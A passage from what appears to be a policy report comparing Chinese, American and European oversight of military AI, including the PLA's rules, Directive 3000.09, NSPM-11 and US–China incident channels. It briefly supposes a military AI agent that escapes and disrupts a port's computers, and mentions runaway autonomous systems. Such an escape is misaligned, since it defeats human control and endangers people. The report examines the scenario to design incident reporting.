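The proposed ban covers weapons with all five characteristics. A hypothetical PLA drone swarm that finds and attacks vehicles without human approval would fall outside the ban if operators could send it an abort signal, if it attacked only military vehicles, or if its software stayed fixed after it left the factory. The list is open-ended ("not limited to" these five), but adding characteristics would narrow the ban further if a weapon had to have them all.

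A weapon that kills regardless of its target is already unlawful, so the ban would add little to existing law. Armies would also give up little, because few commanders want a weapon that they can't stop and that keeps learning unpredictable things.

One argument for starting with a narrow ban is that it may attract the countries that build the weapons. China's model is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which bans lasers designed to blind people permanently but not the many other lasers that armies use. China also argues that general restrictions could weaken legitimate defence, since autonomy in one part of an attack does not necessarily make the attack indiscriminate.

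The working paper's definition of acceptable weapons is much stricter than its proposed ban. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must respect the principles of distinction and proportionality. A swarm with fixed software and no abort signal is therefore neither unacceptable nor acceptable. The paper offers only these two categories, and many weapons of real concern would fit neither.

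China is also unclear about what belongs to the "killing chain". It treats a reconnaissance drone as an example of autonomy outside the chain, and so of no humanitarian concern, but two paragraphs later it counts observation and orientation as links in the chain. If a reconnaissance drone mislabels a bus as a missile launcher and passes that label to a battery, the error starts with the drone.

For acceptable weapons, countries would decide on "their own specific measures and implementation mechanism". The paper does not describe China's.

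China's position has changed little since. In October 2025 its UN delegation again supported negotiating a binding treaty once conditions were ripe, and in December it abstained on a General Assembly resolution about autonomous weapons. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports a June 2026 speech in which Li's successor said relevant weapon systems should remain under human control "at all times". That phrase is stronger than the 2021 wording about suspension, but it still applies only to "relevant" systems, a term that remains undefined.

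### The military AI summits

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI (REAIM) began in The Hague in February 2023. China joined about 60 countries there in endorsing a short "call to action". It did not endorse the more detailed "blueprint for action" that a similar number of countries supported in Seoul in September 2024. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration, but China and the United States did not.

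China therefore supported the vaguest of the three texts, which could mean that it avoids more specific commitments. The Seoul blueprint, for example, called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Xi and Joe Biden both affirmed that principle when they met two months later, so it can hardly have been China's only objection to the blueprint.

The venue may have been part of the reason. In its 2025 white paper, China objects to "discriminatory and exclusive" rules made by groups of countries and says the UN should lead. Either way, China's signature at The Hague did not create a rule for the PLA, because the call to action was not legally binding.

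### The white paper and the defence minister

China's November 2025 white paper on arms control was its first in 20 years. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* compares it with those of 1995 and 2005 and finds that the chapter on emerging fields, which includes AI, is new. Only a few paragraphs cover military AI. They repeat that weapons must be under human control and add that the purpose is "to prevent unauthorized actions".

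In one sentence about itself, China states that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", but then describes how it is advancing its own military use of AI. Without a definition of an arms race, it is hard to imagine evidence that would show China breaking this promise.

The paper comes closest to describing internal rules in a line on quality control. According to the paper, China "highlights the necessity to establish" a quality control system and a risk response mechanism, and it strengthens education in AI-related military ethics. The quoted wording suggests that the system and mechanism don't yet exist or aren't complete. This may be reading too much into an English translation of an official document, but the paper is more concrete elsewhere. Its biosecurity section names a Chinese law and the ministries that carry it out, while its military AI section names two Chinese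 diplomatic initiatives and no domestic rule.

On 16 September 2026, at the Xiangshan Forum defence conference in Beijing, Defence Minister Dong Jun called for security dialogues on AI, outer space and the deep sea, with more work on assessing risks, sharing experience and making rules, according to China.com, a Chinese news site. Infox, a Russian outlet relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that he cited worries about the misuse of military AI as a reason for governments to coordinate regulation. He was calling for oversight between countries and did not announce a rule for the PLA.

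The defence ministry's summary of the speech is even vaguer. In it, the Chinese armed forces offer to work with other militaries on security governance in "emerging fields", with no mention of AI. If the ministry had just committed its troops to something new, it would probably have said so, even in a short summary.

Dong speaks for the armed forces abroad, so his remarks carry more military weight than an ambassador's, but he does not command those forces. He told the forum that security governance should be judged by what it achieves, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead*. That is a fair test for the PLA, though outsiders can see few of the outcomes.

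### Rules inside the PLA

Some published rules that are not specifically about AI still apply to it, and they bind the people who make and buy Chinese weapons. The most useful is a 2010 regulation from the State Council and the CMC on the quality of weapons and equipment, including the software used in weapons. Developers must have software that affects a weapon's performance or safety independently tested and evaluated. The defence-industry regulator and the army's equipment authorities both supervise the work.

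A model that steers a missile is software that affects performance and safety, so it should need an independent test. However, the regulation is older than modern machine learning. Testers can compare ordinary software's behaviour with a written specification, but a trained model has no complete specification, and it may pass every trial in clear weather and fail in fog. The regulation doesn't cover how to choose the trials or what to do when a unit retrains the model after delivery.

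Other rules are known mainly from announcements. Chinese state media published summaries, but not the full texts, of general CMC regulations on military equipment in late 2020 and of rules on testing and evaluating equipment in early 2022. These rules very likely apply to drones and command systems that contain AI, but we can only guess whether they include anything specific to learning systems.

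| Subject | What outsiders have | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of weapons software | Published joint regulation of 2010 | Independent testing is a duty, though not one designed for AI |
| Research ethics | Published 2023 measures with a CMC committee among the issuers | Military acceptance of the principles; a duty on PLA laboratories is uncertain |
| Equipment testing | Announcements of CMC rules | The rules exist; their treatment of AI is unknown |
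| Military data and networks | Laws telling the CMC to write rules | Rules probably exist; their content is unknown |
| Human control of autonomous weapons | Diplomatic statements | China's stated policy, not the text of any order |

The last row is the one that most concerns other governments, and it has the weakest evidence.

### What Chinese military writers worry about

Chinese defence experts discuss the weaknesses of military AI quite openly. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The experts described trouble with collecting and managing data, with sensors and communications, and with defending networks. They also worried that the army could not test AI systems properly or trust them in combat.

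A military would want rules for these problems. For example, someone has to decide whether a model trained on too few real radar tracks may still be used at sea.

Because the study relies on published articles, it shows which worries appear in print but not how many officers share them. The writers include academics and engineers as well as people in uniform. An engineer who wants a bigger budget has a reason to emphasize problems, and an officer with a very alarming test result would probably not be allowed to publish it. The study also came out before the army's 2025 tenders for DeepSeek. In later papers, some military researchers complained about unstable advice and tests with too few samples, which suggests that the worry persisted.

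The PLA's main newspaper printed a milder version on the eve of Dong's speech. In it, Xie Siqiang, of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, wrote that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgements and that runaway autonomous systems could escalate a conflict. He was writing about AI in armies generally and wanted international rules. The article shows that the PLA lets its researchers name loss of control as a military danger, though it is not an admission about a particular Chinese system. In July 2026, researchers from the same academy also attended a Tsinghua University seminar on managing the risks of military AI, according to CISS (2026), the university's security studies centre.

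### Secret rules or few rules

China's public silence has two obvious explanations. The PLA may have strict AI rules that it keeps secret, or it may have few.

The PLA could plausibly have rules for military AI that it keeps secret. The law doesn't require it to publish military regulations, and China says little even about weapons that it must control very tightly. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, expects the white paper to disappoint readers who hoped for more openness about the nuclear arsenal, and thinks such openness was never likely. This reticence doesn't imply that Chinese nuclear missiles lack launch procedures. Publishing a detailed rule on autonomous drones could also help an enemy. If the PLA disclosed the conditions under which a drone breaks off an attack, its opponents would try to create them.

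Secrecy doesn't fully explain why none of the statements discussed here, from 2021 to September 2026, refers to CMC regulations on testing military AI. The PLA often announces a regulation without releasing the text, as it did with its equipment rules. A notice that the CMC had issued such regulations, with the number of articles and a line about human control, would reveal almost nothing and would help Chinese diplomats a good deal.

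Other signs suggest that the rules are few or unfinished. As late as 2021, writing in Chinese state media showed no official PLA consensus on AI's basic attributes, and without one, testing rules are hard to write. Many AI contracts have had deadlines of a few months. The white paper's quality control system seems to be only a plan so far.

The truth is probably somewhere between the two. General rules on equipment, software and secrecy almost certainly apply to military AI, and individual services or laboratories may have added strict procedures of their own. Rules written specifically for AI across the whole PLA are probably recent, incomplete or both. This is a low-confidence assessment because it rests mostly on what China has not said. A single procurement notice citing a military standard for testing AI would make it more likely that secret rules exist, particularly if it named the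 tests.

### Party control as a reason for restraint

The PLA has its own reason to keep machines under human control. It is the Party's army, with political commissars at many levels to keep it loyal, and its leaders treat any force that acts without orders as a political danger as well as a military one. If a drone swarm opened fire near Taiwan without orders, it would preempt a decision that belongs to Xi. The white paper presents human control as a way to prevent "unauthorized actions", which the Party would want to do even without a foreign audience.

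According to the doctrine in the white paper, people and not weapons should decide the outcome of a war, an idea that goes back to Mao. Chinese writing on AI in war likewise tends to describe machines as helping commanders rather than replacing them.

This is evidence of restraint, and in one respect it is better than a diplomatic promise because the Party would be protecting its own power. The evidence is strongest for the largest decisions and weaker for a single drone over a battlefield, where some Chinese commentators expect automation to further reduce people's role in the decision. A weapon that needs permission for each shot becomes useless when the enemy jams its radio link, so an army that expects jamming has a strong reason to give its weapons permission in advance.

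Obedience also doesn't guarantee safety. A missile can be launched as ordered and still strike a ferry because its software misidentified it as a warship. Party control governs who gives the order, but a good testing rule is needed to check whether the machine can carry it out without killing the wrong people. A leader who distrusts his officers might even prefer machines, because they don't hesitate or defect.

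Other governments also can't tell when the Party's calculation changes. Suppose a Chinese drone swarm loses contact with its operators 30 kilometres from an American destroyer. The PLA may require the drones to turn back, to circle until the link returns or to continue to their target. The destroyer's captain has a few minutes to decide whether to shoot them down, and he can't predict which they will do just from knowing that the Party values control. Even if the PLA had published a rule like the Pentagon's for autonomous weapons, he might not be able to predict it, and the PLA could break the rule. But if the rule required drones to turn back and these kept coming, he would at least know that something had gone wrong or that someone had chosen to attack.

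## Military exemptions in American and European AI rules

European and American civilian AI rules leave out the military, as China's do, and the European rules do so more explicitly than most Chinese texts. However, the Pentagon publishes its main rule on autonomous weapons, while the PLA has published nothing similar.

### The EU AI Act

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies regardless of who sells or uses them, so a private company that builds a targeting model for the French army is exempt, as is the army.

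The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. Under *Recital 24* of the European Union's Act, which explains the clause, the Act covers a military system if somebody uses it for another purpose, even temporarily. If an army lent its image-recognition software to the police for crowd control, the Act would cover that use. A company that sells one system to both hospitals and armies must comply with the Act, but the army may use its copy without complying. An army can also use a purely civilian product for defence without being subject to the Act, much as a PLA unit can run a public chatbot's model on a closed network.

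The exclusion mentions only AI systems, and the Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. A developer that offers such a model to the public must still meet those duties even if an army is a customer. European armies may therefore benefit somewhat from civilian rules through their suppliers, as the PLA may.

Recital 24 bases the exclusion partly on the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. It also treats public international law as the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Like the CAC, the EU's legislators were dealing with a subject mostly outside their authority. In the EU it belonged to 27 national governments, whereas in China it belonged to a military commission.

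Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, argues that the AI Act's military exclusion conflicts with EU case law and that a future ruling could narrow it. The EU's top court has held that a government can't escape EU law merely by citing national security, and in 2021 it found that EU working-time rules can cover soldiers on ordinary guard duty. But guard duty is very different from choosing targets, and the Act's exclusion is explicit. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, has the stated aim of simplifying its implementation, and extending the Act to armies would work against that aim.

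### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in Vilnius. The convention does not cover national defence. The European Commission (2025) attributes this to the organisation's founding statute, which has kept defence outside its work since 1949.

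The convention exempts national security activities on the condition that they are consistent with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) therefore goes too far in calling the national security clause a "blanket exemption". The defence clause has no such condition, so the convention places more limits on a spy agency's surveillance model than on an army's targeting model.

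European soldiers remain subject to other laws, including the laws of war. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the Council of Europe, held that Britain had failed to properly investigate its soldiers' killing of several civilians in Iraq. If a European army killed civilians because its software misclassified their car as a military vehicle, their relatives might bring a similar case, though only after the deaths.

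Neither the AI Act nor the convention requires anyone to write an equivalent rule for the military. China's data and cybersecurity laws formally require more, because they assign that task to the Central Military Commission (CMC).

### Civilian rules in the United States

The United States has no general AI statute that would need to exempt the Pentagon. The nearest civilian equivalent is M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office on how federal agencies use AI. It does not cover national security systems, a legal category that includes weapons and the command of troops but excludes routine business. The memorandum therefore applies to an army office that uses AI to process pay, but not to a unit that uses it to find targets. China's data law does not distinguish between military data and an army's ordinary paperwork in this way.

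American states cannot fill the gap left by military exemptions. The Supreme Court held in 1920 that Maryland could not even require a postal worker to have a state licence to drive a government truck, so a state is very unlikely to succeed in licensing the Pentagon's drones. States can regulate the Pentagon's suppliers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. As in China, these duties apply to the developer, not to the military's use of the model.

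### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon governs autonomous weapons through its own directive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is publicly available online.

The directive allows weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" is about as vague as China's "relevant weapon systems", but the directive adds procedures that the Chinese position papers lack. The Pentagon's policy chief, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a third senior official must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins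 and again before troops receive them. The armed forces must also test the weapons under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

A ship's defences against incoming missiles do not need the senior review if an operator supervises them. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the weapon must still pass a legal review.

One provision affects drones that lose contact with their operators. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. A swarm with a jammed radio link can't get that input, so it would have to break off once it could no longer stay within its limits. But the commander may have set limits wide enough for it to carry on, and the captain of a ship in its path would not know those limits.

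Directive 3000.09 also does not cover much of military AI, including cyber tools and software that is not part of a weapon. A model that recommends targets for an officer to approve can therefore fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. Under the current definitions, Chinese officials who read only the directive would learn little about how American staff officers use language models.

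### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's general executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Biden's separate policy for national security, National Security Memorandum 25, stayed in place until 5 June 2026, when Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum also rescinded the older policy's associated guidance, which had barred agencies from removing people from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, though the same limit may survive in the memorandum's classified annex or elsewhere.

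NSPM-11 makes faster adoption of AI its first aim. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement from the American privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's language on rights lip service. The memorandum still requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines each of these words. Controllability, for example, means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. China's 2021 position paper has no such definition.

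The memorandum also required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update was due on 3 September, but no new version appears to have come out by early December.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a quick rewrite might shorten testing or reduce commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, objected in a letter to Congress that the directive's key phrase is undefined and that officials can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote.

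*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law and define what human judgement requires, including a way to intervene or end an attack and records of how a system selected its targets. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and create a repository of failures and near misses. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang was uncertain whether the Senate language would pass the full Congress.

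### Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude

American developers can also try to restrict military use through their contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prohibited two main uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, which led to a conflict with Anthropic within weeks.

The Pentagon wanted to remove the limits from Anthropic's contract, and the company refused. By 26 February, the Pentagon had given the company an ultimatum and raised the prospect of using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might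 spy on or sabotage military systems. It signed a contract with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI instead, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

Anthropic defended its limits partly on grounds of reliability. An autonomous weapon may have to tell a soldier from a civilian with nobody checking its answer, and a developer may know better than its customer how often the model makes that mistake. The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight within the law, and that troops can't depend on software whose maker might withdraw it during a war. Both arguments have some force. A company's terms of use are a poor substitute for public law, but allowing "any lawful use" limits the military only as much as the law does, and no American statute sets detailed rules for autonomous weapons.

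NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's side of this argument into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or stop the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks.

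Courts have reached different conclusions about the government's designations of Anthropic. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

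The majority accepted that the control a developer needs to enforce its limits could itself count as a danger, and this reasoning matters for other companies too. Even a developer that wins in court can't make the army buy from it, so such limits last only while every capable supplier insists on them.

Anthropic was at least able to refuse the Pentagon's demands in public, sue the government and win one of its cases, which a Chinese supplier probably could not have done. Foreign governments also learned from the dispute what the Pentagon wanted from its suppliers, which they could not have found in Directive 3000.09.

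### Disclosure and outside scrutiny

| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the military exempt from civilian AI rules? | Ordinarily yes from CAC rules; the data and cybersecurity laws leave military matters to the CMC | Yes for weapons and other national security systems | Yes, where the purpose is exclusively military |
| Is there a separate military rule? | General rules on equipment and software; no known rule specifically for AI across the PLA | Directive 3000.09 and NSPM-11 | None in the AI Act; national governments make their own |
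| Is it public? | The 2010 rule on weapons software is; most CMC rules are not | Yes, apart from a classified annex and the reviews of particular weapons | Depends on the country |
| Who can check it? | Bodies under the CMC and the Party | Congress, its auditors and, in some disputes, the courts | National parliaments, auditors and courts |

China's military exemption is normal by American and European standards. Civilian regulators rarely have the clearances or expertise to inspect weapons, and no major power wants them to control its air defences. A foreign government that treated the exemption as a sign of bad faith would have to distrust the Europeans as well. China differs more in how little it publishes about the rules that govern its military instead, and in having no outside body that can report on whether the army follows them.

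Outside audits can make weaknesses in military AI oversight public. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recently examined the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. Chinese analysts could read this unfavourable finding as easily as American ones. If a similar PLA office had seven vacancies, its auditors would report to the CMC, and foreigners would probably never hear of it.

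The United States does not disclose some of the details a rival would most want to know. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). China can therefore read the review procedure but can't tell which weapons have been through it. This year's Pentagon budget request would also cut two-thirds of the funding for the office that independently tests weapons, as Liang notes.

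### The Chinese reply

A Chinese diplomat could answer that a published policy is worth little if the government that issued it can waive or rewrite it. The record supports much of this argument. Biden's national security memorandum lasted about 19 months. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review of a weapon in an urgent case, and a war over Taiwan would produce many urgent cases. The last section of NSPM-11 provides that nobody can enforce it against the government in court. When a private company tried to hold the Pentagon to stricter limits, the government replaced the company.

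Chinese analysts have followed these changes. Fudan University's account of NSPM-11 cites an American analysis of the memorandum's clause on suppliers. That analysis links the clause to the Anthropic dispute and interprets it as reducing companies' freedom to interrupt or modify their models during national security missions. A reader in Shanghai could easily see that as removing a safeguard.

The reply is weaker as a defence of Chinese secrecy. The CMC can also rewrite its rules at any time, and it does not have to tell anyone. When Trump replaced the American policy, China could compare the new text with the old one, and a senator's objections were public within a week. A government that sees another loosen a rule can at least adjust its own plans.

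That advantage shrinks when the change is secret. NSPM-11 has a classified annex, and the Pentagon would not necessarily announce that it had waived a review. China would then be relying on a published procedure that no longer applied to the weapon it faced, which could be worse than knowing it had no information.

The Senate bill would address part of the objection. A president can't rewrite a statute alone, so the rules for American weapons would be harder to change than Directive 3000.09 or a CMC regulation. But a Chinese officer would still have to guess whether a particular American drone had passed its review.

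## The US–China understandings of 2024 and 2026

Since 2024 the United States and China have held talks on AI to reduce this guesswork. Civilian officials did most of the negotiating, so it is unclear how much of what they agreed applies to the PLA.

### Geneva, May 2024

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which also included the Commerce Department. A Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the NDRC, the science ministry and the CAC.

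Neither government mentioned its defence ministry in its public account. An officer could have sat behind the diplomats without being mentioned, but the governments would probably have mentioned a PLA delegation with authority to discuss its own systems.

The talks produced no agreement. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. China brought up AI again as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS (2026) found the following May that no further discussions had taken place.

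### The statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the American wording that Lonergan (2026) quotes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* China's account of the meeting included the same principle.

This is the understanding that most clearly concerns the PLA. The text doesn't name either army, but it covers nuclear weapons, and the PLA holds China's.

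The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. Suppose an early-warning model wrongly reports 40 incoming missiles and recommends a response, and a leader with eight minutes to decide accepts the recommendation. A software error would then have led to nuclear war even though a human controlled the decision, as the statement requires. Lonergan warns that bringing AI into the decision-making of two nuclear powers creates new risks.

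Neither government has published rules for carrying out the statement. A year after Lima, an article in Breaking Defense (2025) was still suggesting that Trump and Xi ask their governments to work out how to implement and verify it. The article also proposed bringing in other nuclear powers, since Britain and France had made similar statements. CNAS wanted to move discussion of AI in nuclear operations to working-level specialists.

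Agreement on AI in nuclear weapons may not lead to agreement on other military AI, and a promise about drones or cyber tools would probably be harder to get. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that nuclear uses of AI may offer more room for cooperation than other uses. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* is more sceptical and calls nuclear use "likely a class of one", because neither country would willingly give up AI's advantages in any other military capability.

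### September 2026: the AI channel and the military memorandum

The talks resumed through economic officials. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, with discussions to start within weeks.

In September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the American side proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. China's commerce ministry described the AI talks that month as the first under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). That mechanism also handles tariffs and is an unlikely place to discuss how the PLA tests a targeting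 system.

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes the passage on AI from each list.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
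| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| What counts as an incident | No definition | No definition |
| Role of the armed forces | None given | None given |

"Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference is probably harmless, but most people use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting a fault in a simple image classifier could claim that it was not "Super Intelligence".

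The lack of a definition of "incident" matters more. The word could cover a stolen model, a chatbot that helps a terrorist, a drone that attacks the wrong boat, or all of these.

The Chinese list also separates AI from military matters. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the AI dialogue and incident channel as item 7 of eight. The armed forces appear in a separate paragraph after the numbered items. There the two militaries agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", and to keep searching for the remains of missing American servicemen.

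In that paragraph the parties are "the Chinese and U.S. militaries", while in item 7 they are "the two sides". The drafters named the armed forces when they meant them, which suggests that the AI channel is a civilian project. The evidence isn't conclusive, because "the two sides" could include everyone who works for either government. The sentence on the memorandum doesn't mention AI.

The memorandum grew out of earlier military talks. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Chinese Defense Minister Dong Jun agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems (Indo-Pacific Defense Forum, *U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'*, 2025). Ten months later, the two militaries had promised to conclude a text but had not yet done so.

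### Who would report an accident in a PLA system?

Suppose the PLA builds an AI agent to defend its networks, and the agent escapes and begins disrupting the computers of an American port. The unit would presumably report this up the chain of command to the CMC. Neither September text specifies who would then tell Washington.

Several civilian bodies could do it. The commerce ministry took part in the September talks. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department is responsible for AI, and its head is also the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs. The CAC has the most technical knowledge. But none of them can order the PLA to explain what happened, so they could pass on only what the CMC chose to tell them.

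In January 2007 the PLA destroyed an old weather satellite with a missile, and the Foreign Ministry took 12 days to confirm it publicly. Outsiders disagreed about whether the diplomats had known of the test or were waiting for permission to speak. An American official waiting for news about the port would also be unable to tell whether Chinese diplomats were uninformed or waiting for permission.

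Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, nevertheless recommend putting the channel in civilian agencies, because political quarrels disrupt military contacts especially easily. They suggest the Foreign Ministry and the CAC on the Chinese side, and the State Department, supported by the government's centre for testing AI models, on the American side. They would limit the channel to technical facts about shared dangers such as malfunctions, theft and loss of control, and exclude clearly adversarial incidents that one side attributes to the other's government.

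That limit makes sense for stolen models but is awkward in the port case. The channel would cover the incident if the agent escaped by accident but not if the PLA sent it. In the first hours, the Americans wouldn't know which had happened, and finding out would be their main reason for calling. To report a malfunction, the Chinese would have to admit that the agent was theirs.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a dialogue with military and non-military subgroups and a structure adapted from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. It also proposes adapting existing defence channels for military AI that acts in the physical world, such as drones. Under this design, a PLA officer could report a PLA accident to an American officer without waiting for a civilian ministry to learn of it.

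Tianjiao Jiang, a Chinese scholar at Fudan University, has proposed something similar. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), he and Brookings' Melanie Sisson each recommend steps for the two governments. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Jiang's proposal for a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity and that the other might mistake the response for an attack. With a hotline, a government could at least say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

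The existing military phone line is much too slow for this. Elmgren and Koh point out that the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

The United States has a similar gap. The State Department could not report an accident in a Pentagon system unless the Pentagon told it about the accident, and the Pentagon would have its own reasons not to tell it, especially if the system was secret.

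### What each side said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen. In a television interview the next day, Bessent gave the fullest account of what they had agreed about military AI, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. He said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

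These promises differ in scope. A rule for "any military decisions" would cover one drone's choice to target a truck, whereas a rule for launching a "major military operation" would be satisfied if a general ordered the invasion and machines then chose every target.

The leaders more likely meant the weaker version, if they agreed on any wording at all. The broadest version would conflict with published American policy, because a Pentagon directive allows weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The weaker version would change little, since no government is known to want software that can start a war without orders.

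No official Chinese text appears to confirm even the weaker version. Xinhua's report of the meeting, which the PLA's English website republished as China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

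Xi's sentence doesn't mention military decisions. Xinhua also presents it as something Xi said the countries should do, whereas a few paragraphs earlier it reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The plan could include military AI, but Xinhua doesn't describe its contents.

The sentence is also close to what China had already said in its account of the September meeting, which Lonergan quotes: "AI must be kept under human control". The two Chinese texts alone give no reason to think that Shenzhen produced anything new about armies.

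Bessent may still be right. Leaders often say more in private than their press offices publish, and Xinhua's report doesn't contradict him. But as Treasury secretary, he had an incentive to make one of the main achievements of his president's trip sound firm. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails," but the phrase adds little without a list of them.

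If the two governments write the promise down, they will need to define "meaningful human control." Jiang had urged them in September to agree on a definition so that they could not use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Sisson's proposal is more precise than anything reported from Shenzhen. She would give humans sole authority to begin AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Neither government has publicly endorsed either proposal.

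### The November exchange and the G20

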